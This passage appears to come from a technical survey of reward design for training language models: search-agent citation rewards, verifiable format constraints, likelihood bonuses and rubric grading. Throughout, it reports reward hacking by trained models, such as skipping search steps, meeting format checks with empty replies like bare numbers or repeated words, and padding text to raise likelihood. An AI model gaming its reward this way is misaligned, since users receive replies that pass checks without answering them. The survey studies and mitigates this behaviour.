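|---|---|---|---|
| Half correct | 2 correct, 5 of 5 statements | +1.00 | +1.19 |
| Half correct | 2 correct, 2 of 5 statements | +1.00 | +0.79 |
| Half correct | 4 wrong | −1.00 | −0.99 |
| All correct | 4 correct, 5 of 5 statements | none | +1.00 |
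| All correct | 4 correct, 2 of 5 statements | none | −1.00 |

In the half-correct group, C-GRPO still makes the shortcut more likely, though by less than the outcome reward does. In the all-correct group, the outcome reward gives no signal, while C-GRPO discourages the shortcut about as strongly as it discourages wrong answers in the half-correct group. The value of *a* makes no difference there, because dividing by the standard deviation cancels it. C-GRPO therefore discourages shortcuts most on questions that the policy already answers reliably.

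### Results with C-GRPO

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned two Qwen3 models on 832 successful searches by a stronger model. They then ran reinforcement learning on 2,234 synthetic questions, with eight rollouts per question. During training, a rollout could use at most 64,000 tokens of context, including the agent's own text and the pages it read. DeepSeek-V3.2 judged both the answers and the statements.

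The table gives accuracy in percent with a limit of 128,000 tokens. E-GRPO is an earlier method that gives wrong answers partial credit for finding the stored intermediate entities.

| Model | Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch | GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4B | Before reinforcement learning | 14.1 | 16.6 | 44.3 | 46.0 |
| 4B | GRPO, outcome only | 14.7 | 17.5 | 41.3 | 41.1 |
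| 4B | E-GRPO | 14.5 | 20.2 | 45.0 | 42.4 |
| 4B | C-GRPO | 17.5 | 24.7 | 54.0 | 50.2 |
| 30B | Before reinforcement learning | 20.5 | 24.7 | 54.3 | 50.8 |
| 30B | GRPO, outcome only | 18.9 | 26.1 | 52.0 | 51.1 |
| 30B | E-GRPO | 18.5 | 24.0 | 55.7 | 55.3 |
| 30B | C-GRPO | 24.8 | 33.3 | 57.7 | 56.3 |

Outcome-only training raised the 30B model's BrowseComp score from 12.2% to 16.0% at the 64,000-token limit used in training, but lowered it from 20.5% to 18.9% at a longer limit. The researchers think the agent learned shortcuts that worked within the shorter limit but left it unable to use the extra tokens. Rollouts that exceeded the training limit got zero reward, which favoured short searches, and the number of tool calls was still falling late in training. Under C-GRPO, it fell at first and then rose.

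The agents' responses changed less than their scores. On a set of BrowseComp questions averaging 10.1 statements each, the 30B model passed all three checks on an average of 4.5 statements before reinforcement learning, 4.0 after outcome-only training and 5.2 after C-GRPO. Even the best agent left about half of the statements without connected evidence.

The 4B model's BrowseComp score fell from 17.5% to 16.5% without the names check and to 15.1% without the connection check. Without the connection check, the agent learned to satisfy isolated statements with entities unrelated to its answer. The score also varied with the weight *a*, from 13.0% at *a* = 0.1 to 17.0% at *a* = 0.5.

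The method depends heavily on the judge model. Three passes through the training questions produce about 53,600 rollouts, and each rollout needs up to three judge calls, one each for the answer, the names and the sources, for a total of up to about 160,000 calls. In a manual review of 10 rollouts, the judge was correct on 97.7% of the names and 95.1% of the source decisions. Those rollouts came from the 30B model before reinforcement learning, so the review does not measure the judge's accuracy on a policy that has trained against it.

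### Crediting the search that found the evidence

A later comparison in *STAMP* (Xu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) did not reproduce C-GRPO's advantage. It started from the same 30B Qwen3 model but used different fine-tuning data and training questions. It tested three rewards, each with and without the paper's own method, also called STAMP.

| Training | BrowseComp | BrowseComp-ZH | xbench-DeepSearch |
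|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 11.1 | 20.4 | 57.0 |
| GRPO, outcome only | 18.9 | 30.8 | 70.0 |
| GRPO with STAMP | 20.9 | 36.3 | 73.0 |
| C-GRPO | 18.3 | 31.1 | 69.0 |
| C-GRPO with STAMP | 20.5 | 34.6 | 71.0 |
| E-GRPO | 15.9 | 27.7 | 65.0 |
| E-GRPO with STAMP | 17.0 | 29.4 | 65.0 |

The training questions may explain the difference. In this dataset, 40% of the questions had only one hidden entity, so an agent had few steps to skip. Outcome-only training also improved the model at the longer context limit, whereas in Zhang and colleagues' experiment it made the 30B model worse on BrowseComp. C-GRPO may help only when an agent can take shortcuts on the training questions and still be rewarded.

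STAMP needs more stored information than CaRR. Each training question comes with a graph of the correct intermediate entities and the relations between them. A judge model checks the cited pages against this graph, and a relation counts only if the pages support both entities and the fact that connects them. Agents answered correctly 18% of the time when they found none of the stored evidence, 31% when they found only entities and 69% when they also confirmed a relation.

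The method gives credit to the search or page visit that first brought up a supporting page. In correct rollouts, 83.5% of steps produced no evidence, yet ordinary GRPO gives all of them the same advantage. STAMP assigns 0.03 for each confirmed entity or relation, divided among the pages that support it, with a maximum of 0.10 per step. It then adjusts the advantage A of that step:

- if A is positive: A × (1 + credit)
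- if A is negative: A × (1 − credit)

The advantage of a step with a credit of 0.06 rises from +1.73 to +1.83 in a correct rollout, and from −0.58 to −0.55 in a wrong one. A useful search in a wrong rollout gets a slightly smaller penalty, but never a positive advantage.

The gains are sensitive to these settings. Raising the maximum credit per step to 0.15 gave a BrowseComp score of 16.3%. Reducing the credit from 0.03 to 0.01 should make STAMP behave almost like ordinary GRPO, but it scored 17.8%, about a point below ordinary GRPO. Random variation between training runs could therefore account for part of the two-point gain.

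### Looking for evidence against a candidate

CaRR and STAMP reward evidence that supports an answer. Looking for evidence against a candidate answer can be faster, because one failed condition rules it out. *FALCA* (Dou, Luo and colleagues, 2026) builds an agent around this idea. A Searcher proposes candidates, and separate copies of the model, called Falsifiers, look for evidence that each candidate is wrong. A Falsifier returns a verdict of "reject", "survive" or "uncertain", along with the failed conditions and suggestions for further searches.

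In one run, the Searcher proposed Alibaba. The Falsifier found that the company's listing year and its finance chief's background and appointment date did not fit the question. The Searcher then switched to another company, VNET, confirmed the remaining conditions and answered correctly.

The training reward is less specific than the design suggests. A judge model scores each step from −1 (harmful) to 2 (critical). A step can score highly for ruling out an unsupported candidate, finding reliable evidence, or resolving a conflict between sources. The full reward also gives credit for intermediate goals and the final answer.

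The table gives the average score of a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3.5 model on five benchmarks.

| System | Average |
|---|---|
| Untrained model, no Falsifier | 51.8 |
| Untrained model with Falsifier | 55.5 |
| After fine-tuning on successful runs | 60.5 |
| After reinforcement learning, final-answer reward only | 60.1 |
| After reinforcement learning, full reward | 64.7 |
| Full training, Falsifier removed | 52.8 |

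Reinforcement learning helped only when the reward covered intermediate steps. In about 66% of groups, all rollouts had the same final reward, so comparing only final answers would often have given no signal. The Falsifier was clearly important to the finished system, but no experiment isolates the effect of rewarding the agent for ruling out candidates.

### Rewarding reasoning that follows the retrieved text

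An agent can find good evidence and then ignore it. Zhou, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Correctness*, found that the reasoning of Search-R1, which trains on exact match alone, made proper use of the text it had just retrieved only about 61% of the time across seven question-answering benchmarks. Their method, VERITAS, adds two *faithfulness* rewards:

reward = exact match + 0.05 × (reasoning follows the retrieved text) + 0.02 × (answer follows the reasoning)

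A 14-billion-parameter model, trained on 24,000 examples labelled by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, judges the first kind of faithfulness. A program checks the second by testing whether the answer appears in the reasoning just before it.

The combined reward raised the first measure to 69% and accuracy from 43.1% to 44.5%. Using only the first faithfulness reward gave 44.7% accuracy. Three training runs with that version averaged between 44.2% and 44.6%, so the gain is small but fairly stable.

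The timing of the faithfulness reward mattered more than the small weights might suggest. The researchers trained with exact match alone for one pass through the data, then phased in the faithfulness reward. When they applied it from the start, faithfulness reached 77% but accuracy was only 43.3%. They describe this as reward hacking. The policy learned to stay close to the retrieved text before it had explored enough ways to find the answer.

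VERITAS does not check whether the agent covered every condition in the question. An agent could reason faithfully from one page, ignore four of five conditions and still get both faithfulness rewards.

### When a page supports a claim that is wrong

A page can support a false statement, and reliable sources can disagree. Chen and colleagues gave GPT-5-mini 50 questions about single figures in company filings. On 38 of them, it usually found the right company on the web but reported a figure that differed from the one in the filing. An AIM ImmunoTech filing, for example, gives a loss of $0.12 per share, while a web source gives $30.92. Reverse stock splits and other changes in the number of shares can cause differences this large. A judge that only checks whether a cited page supports the answer would accept either figure.

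A judge may also have to decide how closely a source must match a clue. The BrowseComp question about the spy mentions her husband, who gave himself away in Asia to "a group of foreign officers". The C-GRPO agent found a page saying that an old acquaintance recognised him in Shanghai. In its reasoning, the agent noted the difference but concluded that it could cite the page anyway. Its final answer, "Australian", was correct.

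CaRR's judge also reads only the pages that the agent cites. If the agent saw another page that contradicted its answer, it could leave that page out without losing reward. Reading every retrieved page would catch some of these cases but require more computation. The judge would still miss contradictory pages that the agent never found.

During training, C-GRPO gives no reward to an answer that doesn't match the reference answer, however well the agent cites it. Citing a false page can therefore earn extra reward only in a rollout that reaches the reference answer.

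### Training without a stored answer

Without a reference answer, a reward based only on the statements could accept more than one correct answer. In the earlier example of a composer who went to prison for political activity, both Ethel Smyth and Mikis Theodorakis were correct, but C-GRPO would give zero to whichever name the question writer had not chosen, because R₀ multiplies the whole reward.

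In the closest experiment, Zhang and colleagues kept the outcome reward but also gave wrong answers credit for the statements they passed. The 4B model's BrowseComp score fell from 17.5% to 13.3%, below its 14.1% before reinforcement learning. When a group contains few correct answers, a wrong answer that meets several conditions can get a positive advantage. For example, if all eight answers are wrong, and one passes four statements while the others pass one each, the best wrong answer gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as the only correct answer in a group of eight would get under an outcome reward.

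Partial credit does not always have this effect. Huang and colleagues gave their coverage bonus to every rollout, and average accuracy rose slightly. But they also kept a reward for matching the reference answer, so their result does not show that rewarding evidence alone is enough.

Another option is to reward an answer only if every statement passes. Near misses would get no reward, but successes would be rare, since the best 30B agent passed only about half of the statements on average. Judge errors would also accumulate across statements. If the judge is right about each statement 95.1% of the time and its errors are independent, a fully supported answer to a ten-statement question would pass only about 60% of the time, and an answer that fails exactly one condition would pass about 3% of the time. That 3% rate could rise during training as the policy learned which kinds of weak evidence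 the judge accepts.

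## Format and wording constraints on free text

Code can check conditions on the form of a text without the sources and judge model needed to check the conditions of a search question. If a user wants an explanation of tides in three paragraphs, with the word "moon" and without commas, a few lines of code can count the paragraphs and search for the word and any commas. The same code works on a recipe or a legal summary, so a developer can write a check once and attach it to thousands of requests.

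*Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) introduced IFEval, a benchmark of 541 prompts that covers 25 types of format and wording constraints. GPT-4 met every constraint in 77% of the prompts. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) notes that some models with only 2 billion parameters scored above 80%. Developers still report IFEval scores, and some also train models on its constraints.

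Even these simple checks make mistakes. If an email has to end with "P.S. I do like the cake" and the model puts that sentence in bold, a plain text comparison rejects it because of the asterisks. IFEval therefore has a second, looser score, for which the check is repeated after removing asterisks, the first line, the last line or any combination of these. The reply is accepted if any version passes. The email now passes, but a reply that is too long can also pass if removing its first line makes it short enough.

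Recent training recipes produce the checks automatically. In *Rufus-Air* (2026), a language model expands hand-written instructions until each has two to six constraints, and writes a Python function for every constraint. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) counted the code-checkable constraints in about 5,000 prompts. Required text made up 31% of these constraints, paragraph counts 22%, required openings 18% and word counts 7%. Prompts averaged fewer than two such constraints each, and the recipe adds rubrics and an overall quality score to cover what the code checks don't.

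### Rewarding the share satisfied

The usual reward is the share of constraints that a reply meets, as in some of the planning tasks. Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026), in *MDP-GRPO*, point out that GRPO's advantages depend only on differences within the group, so eight equally bad replies give no signal. A small difference can also count as much as a large one. If seven replies meet all five constraints and the eighth misses one, the eighth gets an advantage of −2.65, the same as if it had missed all five.

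Salmani-Zarchi and colleagues add a second advantage that measures each reply against a fixed standard, which is to meet half of the *C* constraints:

second advantage = 2√*C* × (reward − 0.5)

If every reply meets one of four constraints, this method gives each reply −1 before further scaling, so the policy still moves away from those replies. Combined with more varied sampling and a limit on the size of advantages, the method raised the share of replies that met every constraint by up to 5% over ordinary GRPO for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model.

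An all-or-nothing reward does about as well as the share reward on ordinary requests. Yamashita, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026), in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings*, trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on prompts with one to five constraints. Before training, the model met every constraint in 27.1% of test prompts. This rose to 56.4% with the all-or-nothing reward and 57.1% with the share reward, and the difference between the two was smaller than the variation between runs. The number of constraints mattered far more than the choice of reward. With the share reward, the model succeeded on 90% of prompts with one constraint but only 20.5% of prompts with five. If it had met each of five constraints independently 90% of the time, it would have succeeded on 59% of those prompts, so the constraints probably interfere with one another, or the longer lists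 contain harder ones.

A policy can also pass a high share of checks while never meeting one of the requirements. In a small programming task with 60 tests, a policy trained on the share reward passed 98% of the tests on average, but had a 0.03% chance of passing the one test in which two rules applied at once. Yamashita and colleagues' alternative ranks one reply above another only if it passes every check the other passes and at least one more. On the instruction prompts, this raised full satisfaction to 61.3%.

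### Transfer to unseen constraints

A model could learn the 25 IFEval constraints without getting better at following instructions in general. To test this, Pyatkin and colleagues built IFBench, which adds 58 new constraints to 300 prompts based on real user requests. One constraint requires twice as many statements as questions, and another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet. GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50%.

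The researchers also wrote 29 constraints for training and used GRPO to train an 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 model on these and the IFEval constraints. Its score rose from 81.1% to 92.2% on IFEval and from 25.5% to 44.6% on IFBench. The largest gain was on constraints about individual words, from 7.0% to 48.1%.

Training on prompts with up to five or six constraints gave better results than training on prompts with up to three, even though the test prompts have at most three. Training on a wider range of numbers than the test uses, such as more varied sentence limits, worked as well as training on the tested range, and often better. Training only on numbers outside the tested range worked worse.

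The 58 test constraints in IFBench vary in how much they differ from the training constraints. One, which requires a keyword at a specified position in a specified sentence, is almost identical to a training constraint. Others are variations, such as requiring ten palindromes where training required one. The gain on IFBench therefore reflects both transfer to new kinds of constraint and practice on similar ones.

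Scores have risen a great deal since. In late November 2026, the highest score on Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* page, which compares commercial and open models, was Grok 4.3's 83.3%.

### Replies that pass without answering

These checks don't test whether the reply answers the request. In an early example from *Tulu 3*, a user asks for the length of a pen, in five paragraphs with dividers between them. The trained model's reply consists of the words "Paragraph 1", "Paragraph 2" and so on up to five. In another example, from Pyatkin and colleagues, a user asks what discount would maximize a flower shop's profit. The reply has to contain certain keywords and at least 972 words, and the model repeats the keywords over and over.

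Large commercial-scale models also sometimes give up the answer to satisfy a constraint. In *Diagnosing and Correcting Reward Hacking in Verifiable Instruction Following*, Yoon, Seo and colleagues (2026) had three judge models rate IFBench replies from 1 to 10 on how well they answered the request. DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 9.33 for an explanation written without any constraint. When the prompt also required exactly five numbers, it replied "No. 0 1 2 3 4," which passed the check but scored 2.00. An explanation can easily contain five numbers, so the model could have met the constraint and still answered the request.

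Among the models that Yoon and colleagues tested, those that met more constraints tended to give worse answers, which complicates the rankings on IFBench. Ai2 (2026), the institute behind the benchmark, noted that Claude models scored only 54% to 59%, while Claude Opus 4.7 ranked near the top of a broader index. An Artificial Analysis employee attributed the mismatch to the fact that instruction following rarely improves as a by-product of training on code and tools. Alternatively, some models may break a constraint to preserve the quality of the answer, and IFBench gives no credit for that.

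Some loss of quality under these constraints is unavoidable. A one-sentence summary whose words must start with successive letters of the alphabet will be worse than an unconstrained one. Two of IFBench's constraint types require the model not to answer the request, so a correct reply scores badly for quality. Comparing the same model on the same prompts before and after training gives better evidence of the reward's effect.

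Yoon and colleagues made this comparison with OLMo 3, Ai2's family of open models, whose developers release checkpoints from before and after reinforcement learning. In all three matched pairs, the later checkpoint met more constraints but gave worse answers. The developers report less uniform results in *Olmo 3* (2025). Their table includes AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to ordinary requests with those of a reference model.

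| Model | Stage | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32B | Before reinforcement learning | 80.6 | 34.4 | 78.6 |
| 32B | After 750 steps | 89.0 | 47.6 | 74.2 |
| 32B | After 2,300 steps | 93.8 | 68.1 | 69.1 |
| 7B | Before reinforcement learning | 75.9 | 28.3 | 50.6 |
| 7B | After reinforcement learning | 88.2 | 41.6 | 52.1 |

The 32B model's score on ordinary requests fell as its IFBench score rose, but the 7B model's did not fall. OLMo 3 also trained on maths, code and general conversation in the same stage, so these figures cannot show which reward caused the change.

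Pyatkin and colleagues' experiment is cleaner because it rewarded only compliance with constraints. Their Tulu 3 model's score on AlpacaEval, which tests answers to ordinary requests, fell from 33.5% to 21.3%, while its score on school-level maths problems barely changed (84.3% to 83.2%).

### The missing factor

Yoon and colleagues use Bayes' rule to show what the reward leaves out. Let *x* be the request, *c* the constraints and *y* the reply. The goal is a reply that is probable given both the request and the constraints:

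p(*y* | *x*, *c*) = p(*c* | *y*, *x*) × p(*y* | *x*) / p(*c* | *x*)

The denominator is the same for every reply, so it does not affect which reply is best. That leaves

p(*y* | *x*, *c*) ∝ p(*c* | *y*, *x*) × p(*y* | *x*)

The first factor is the probability that the reply meets the constraints, which the verifier estimates. The second is how probable the reply would be if the user had made the request without the constraints. The verifier's reward has no term for this second factor.

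Suppose a constraint requires a reply to contain five numbers. One reply explains the topic and includes five numbers, and another is just five numbers. Both meet the constraint, so adding it should not change their relative probability. If the explanation is a million times more probable as a reply to the request alone, it should remain so once the constraint is added, but the verifier gives both replies the same reward.

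The obvious repair is to reward the second factor as well. A long reply always has a tiny total probability, because the probabilities of its tokens multiply, so Yoon and colleagues use the average log-probability per token:

ℓ(*y*; *x*) = (1/|*y*|) × Σ log π(*yₜ* | *x*, earlier tokens)

Here |*y*| is the number of tokens and π is the model from before reinforcement learning. Values closer to zero mean more predictable text.

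A policy can raise the average log-probability of its reply by adding predictable tokens, most easily by repeating itself. Suppose a reply has 50 tokens with an average of −1.5. If the policy repeats the passage for another 450 tokens, the model can predict each one almost perfectly, say at −0.05. The average rises to −0.195, although the user has learned nothing more.

When trained with a bonus for likelihood, a 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote replies more than three times as long as before. The share of unique two-token sequences in them fell from 71% to 18%.

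### A bonus between two likelihoods

Yoon and colleagues' method, CALIF (Calibrated Likelihood for Instruction Following), limits how much likelihood can earn. Before training starts, the original model writes two replies for every prompt, one with the constraints in the prompt and one without. The method scores both replies on the request alone, which gives a lower bound ℓ₀ from the constrained reply and an upper bound ℓ₁ from the unconstrained one. During training, a rollout with likelihood ℓ gets:

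- ℓ below ℓ₀: the share of constraints met
- ℓ from ℓ₀ to ℓ₁: the share met, plus a bonus α if the reply meets at least one constraint
- ℓ above ℓ₁: zero

The standard value of α is 0.1. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound, the bonus disappears and only the rule about replies above ℓ₁ applies.

As an example, take a prompt with two constraints and bounds of −1.6 and −0.9:

| Reply | Constraints met | ℓ | Verifier only | CALIF |
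|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five bare numbers | 2 of 2 | −5.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Full answer | 2 of 2 | −1.2 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Full answer | 1 of 2 | −1.1 | 0.5 | 0.6 |
| Repeated phrases | 2 of 2 | −0.3 | 1.0 | 0 |

The bare numbers still earn a higher reward than a full answer that misses a constraint. The bonus matters most when all the replies pass. If eight replies pass, four of them bare and four full, the verifier alone gives GRPO no signal, while CALIF gives the full answers an advantage of +1 and the bare ones −1. In such a group, α cancels out, as the weight did in C-GRPO. That may be why every value Yoon and colleagues tried, from 0.001 to 1, preserved the quality of the answers.

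The next table gives results for the 1.7B model on IFBench, including versions of CALIF with only one bound.

| Training reward | Constraints met (%) | Quality (1–10) | Average ℓ | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 22.2 | 3.98 | −1.50 | 485 |
| Verifier only | 41.4 | 2.16 | −5.91 | 152 |
| Verifier plus likelihood | 36.8 | 1.91 | −0.68 | 1,677 |
| CALIF | 28.8 | 4.01 | −1.42 | 550 |
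| CALIF without lower bound | 43.0 | 2.16 | −6.83 | 106 |
| CALIF without upper bound | 30.7 | 3.51 | −1.21 | 780 |

The policy again wrote short, empty replies without the lower bound, and its replies became longer and more predictable without the upper bound. Strengthening GRPO's existing penalty for drifting from the original model was not a good substitute for the bounds, because when the penalty was strong enough to keep quality at 3.98, the model met the constraints in only 23.0% of prompts.

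### What the better answers cost

Yoon and colleagues trained five model configurations, from 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, some of which reasoned before answering. The averages on IFBench were:

| Training | Constraints met (%) | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 26.98 | 4.51 |
| Verifier only | 44.93 | 2.96 |
| CALIF | 34.64 | 4.59 |

CALIF kept 7.7 of the 18 points gained in constraint satisfaction, or about 43%. A developer whose software rejects any badly formatted reply might still prefer the verifier-only model.

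However, many of the additional responses that passed after verifier-only training were of little use. On prompts where a model went from failing to passing, quality fell by 2.05 points with the verifier alone and by 0.28 with CALIF. Quality also fell by 1.26 points on prompts that the models had passed before training. In one of these, a user asked what a piece of code does and said that no word should appear more than five times. The original model gave a sound explanation that met the constraint, but after verifier-only training it replied only with the word "config".

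Most of the drop in constraint satisfaction seems to come from the lower bound, since removing it raised the 1.7B model's score from 28.8% to 43.0%. The bound comes from a single reply that may have broken the constraint. For example, if every word must have a prime number of letters, a reply that breaks this rule will read more naturally than one that follows it. A compliant reply could then fall below the bound and miss the bonus, even if it answers the request as well as the constraint allows.

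Judge models produced all the quality scores, and GPT-5.6 Sol was the only judge in the comparison of the five configurations. Its scoring criteria include depth and creativity as well as accuracy, which may favour longer replies. GPT-5.6 Sol also compared 1,500 pairs of replies, seeing each pair in both orders. It chose CALIF's reply both times in 1,065 pairs and the verifier-only model's in 222, but any bias it has in both tests would remain. The CALIF reward does not use a judge, so the policy could not have learned GPT-5.6 Sol's preferences from it.

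On three other benchmarks, which score replies against more varied criteria, CALIF improved on the original models in 40 of 45 comparisons, while verifier-only training did so in 14. CALIF did worse than verifier-only training in only four comparisons, all about format.

### Preference models and intent checks

Other methods use a second model to judge the quality of the reply. Pyatkin and colleagues added a reward model that predicts which replies people prefer. If a reply meets at least one constraint, it gains 1 point when the reward model's score is above a threshold and loses 0.5 otherwise. Each constraint met also earns one point, so a good reply that meets one of two constraints gets 2, while a poor reply that meets both gets 1.5. This rewards quality much more strongly than CALIF's bonus of 0.1 does.

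| Tulu 3 8B | IFEval | IFBench | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 81.1 | 25.5 | 33.5 |
| Verifier only | 92.2 | 44.6 | 21.3 |
| Verifier and preference model | 86.1 | 30 | 31.6 |

The preference model prevented most of the damage on ordinary requests, but also about three quarters of the gain on unseen constraints.

Guo, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *IFDECORATOR*, instead use a judge model that identifies what the user wanted and gives a yes-or-no verdict on whether the reply provides it. The reward is 1 only if the reply passes this intent check and every other check, so an empty reply gets no reward, however well formatted. With a 32-billion-parameter judge, a 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model improved from 72.6% to 83.7% on IFEval, and its average on 12 general benchmarks stayed about the same. When the 7B model acted as its own judge, that average fell by 2.25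 points.

Guo and colleagues measured cheating with code, so the results don't depend on a judge's preferences. They wrote prompts that invite a shortcut, such as a request for a blog title in the form "<<title>>", and checked for replies that copied the placeholder. The intent check reduced the rate of such replies from 14.5% to 7.6%. The rate reached 65.7% when training used code checks alone. The tests detect only four known kinds of shortcut, including dummy list entries and pointless repetition.

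Yoon and colleagues compared CALIF with judge rewards. They kept the 0.1 bonus but gave it to replies that a judge rated above average. The judge was either the original model or a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model.

| Model | Source of the bonus | Constraints met (%) | Quality (1–10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | CALIF | 29.8 | 5.23 |
| Tulu 3 8B | Original model as judge | 28.1 | 4.64 |
| Tulu 3 8B | 30B judge | 26.9 | 5.43 |
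| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | CALIF | 43.3 | 4.95 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | Original model as judge | 39.3 | 5.23 |
| Qwen3-4B, with reasoning | 30B judge | 41.0 | 5.32 |

Training with the 30B judge produced the best answers in both cases, and training with CALIF met the most constraints. The judges had an advantage on quality because they used the same instructions as the final evaluation. They also use more compute and memory, since a judge has to generate a score for every rollout and the larger one stays in memory throughout training. CALIF needs at most one extra pass through a model that GRPO already keeps for its drift penalty.

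## Rubrics graded by a language model

A rubric turns a request into a list of weighted criteria, and the judge model only has to decide whether the reply meets each one. A judge that instead gives one mark for overall quality also has to decide what a good reply contains. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of such methods, calls a rubric *atomic* if every criterion is a single yes-or-no question. By that definition, the statements that CaRR checks against cited pages are an atomic rubric.

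Suppose a user asks how to get coffee out of a wool jumper. An invented rubric might be:

| Weight | Criterion |
|---|---|
| 5 | Says to use cool water |
| 3 | Says to blot the stain |
| 2 | Suggests testing any cleaner on a hidden patch |
| −4 | Recommends chlorine bleach, which damages wool |

The negative weight marks a fault. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, give credit for avoiding it:

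reward = (weights of good criteria met + sizes of the weights of faults avoided) / (sum of all weights, ignoring minus signs)

A reply that meets the first two criteria and does not recommend bleach gets (5 + 3 + 4)/14 = 12/14, or 0.86. An empty reply gets 4/14, or 0.29, because it does not recommend bleach either.

*DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) subtracts the weight of each fault in a reply and divides the result by the sum of the positive weights alone. The same two replies then score 8/10 and 0. The table shows the scores from both formulas for a group of four replies.

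| Reply | Avoidance credited | Faults subtracted | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| First two criteria, no bleach | 0.86 | 0.80 | +1.10 |
| All three criteria, but recommends bleach | 0.71 | 0.60 | +0.42 |
| First criterion only, no bleach | 0.64 | 0.50 | +0.08 |
| Empty | 0.29 | 0 | −1.61 |

Both formulas give the same advantages under GRPO. For any one prompt, each formula is a shifted and rescaled version of the other, and GRPO removes the shift and the scale. The choice of formula matters if the developer adds another reward, because it changes how much the rubric counts relative to that reward.

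The second row has the same weakness as the share-passed rule for trip plans, because the reply that would ruin the jumper still gets an above-average reward.

### Rubrics as Rewards

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) treats RLVR as a rubric whose only criterion is that the answer matches the reference or passes the tests. Adding criteria extends the method to questions with no single right answer.

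"Rubrics as Rewards" uses about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science. GPT-4o and o3-mini wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt based on a reference answer, labelling each criterion essential (weight 1.0), important (0.7), optional (0.3) or pitfall (0.9). Pitfalls are phrased positively, as in "The response avoids misinformation", so a reply gains credit by avoiding them. Qwen2.5-7B was trained on these prompts using GRPO, with 16 replies per prompt and GPT-4o-mini as the judge.

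The researchers compared several ways to produce the reward. In the *explicit* version, the judge decides whether the response meets each criterion, and a program adds up the weights of those it meets. In the *implicit* version, the judge reads the whole rubric and gives a single score from 1 to 10. In two baselines, the judge gives a score from 1 to 10 without a rubric, and in one of these it sees the reference answer.

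The implicit version did best overall. Compared with the plain mark, it improved scores by up to 31% (relative) on HealthBench, a set of 5,000 medical conversations with rubrics written by physicians, and by 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice science test. A fixed list of generic criteria, such as "response is concise", did worse than rubrics written for each prompt. The benefit therefore seems to come more from telling the judge what matters for each prompt than from splitting the judgment into parts.

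A smaller experiment separates the rubric from the reference answer. The researchers trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training reward | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|
| Plain mark | 23.9 |
| Mark, with reference answer | 31.7 |
| Rubric written by a model without reference answer | 32.0 |
| Rubric written by a model with reference answer | 35.9 |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8 |

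A reference answer and a rubric each improve on the plain mark by about 8 points, and a rubric based on a reference answer improves on it by 12. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method significantly outperformed marking with a reference answer, but the difference is only 0.3 points. To be fully effective, a rubric still has to be based on an expert's answer or a good substitute for one.

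In the main comparison, GPT-4o-mini graded responses in both training and the HealthBench test. A policy that had learned to exploit GPT-4o-mini's grading biases would score well on both. The GPQA-Diamond gain does not have this problem, but it is much smaller.

### Code, rubric and overall score together

Some criteria do not need a judge model. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* prepares a rubric and a set of code checks for each prompt before training. During training, a judge model grades each criterion as 0, 0.5 or 1 and separately gives the reply an overall mark out of 10, without seeing the rubric. If the prompt has code checks, the reward is

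reward = (rubric score + share of code checks passed + α × overall score) / (2 + α)

All three scores run from 0 to 1. When α is 1, a reply with a rubric score of 0.8, every code check passed and an overall mark of 6 (scaled to 0.6) gets (0.8 + 1 + 0.6)/3 = 0.8. The weight α falls steadily during training, and at α = 0.2 the same reply gets 0.87. Prompts without code checks use only the other two scores.

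The researchers trained a 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model with different parts of this reward, and also with an existing preference reward model.

| Reward | IFEval | WritingBench |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 57.1 | 50.4 |
| Preference reward model | 56.1 | 58.7 |
| Overall score | 64.6 | 53.2 |
| Rubric | 64.7 | 57.9 |
| Rubric and overall score | 65.7 | 58.4 |
| Rubric, overall score and code | 69.2 | 59.3 |

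Code checks helped most on IFEval. For training on writing, the rubric worked much better than the overall score, although the overall score was better at ranking finished answers (80.0% against 77.0% on RewardBench 2). WritingBench grades by criteria, which may favour the rubric.

Code can also check part of a reply that needs some interpretation. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this for questions about images. For a criterion with an exact answer, such as the time on a clock, a language model copies the relevant value out of the reply and a program compares it with the target. The language model never sees the target, so it cannot copy the right value from there. A judge grades the other criteria without seeing the image, because it might otherwise work out the answer itself and credit a reply that never states it.

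Their reward also has a gate, like the one in ERP-Bench. It drops to zero if a reply fails any essential criterion or only partly meets two of them. If avoiding bleach were essential, the second reply about the jumper would score zero. With three training sets, the method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher than ordinary RLVR, averaged over 15 benchmarks.

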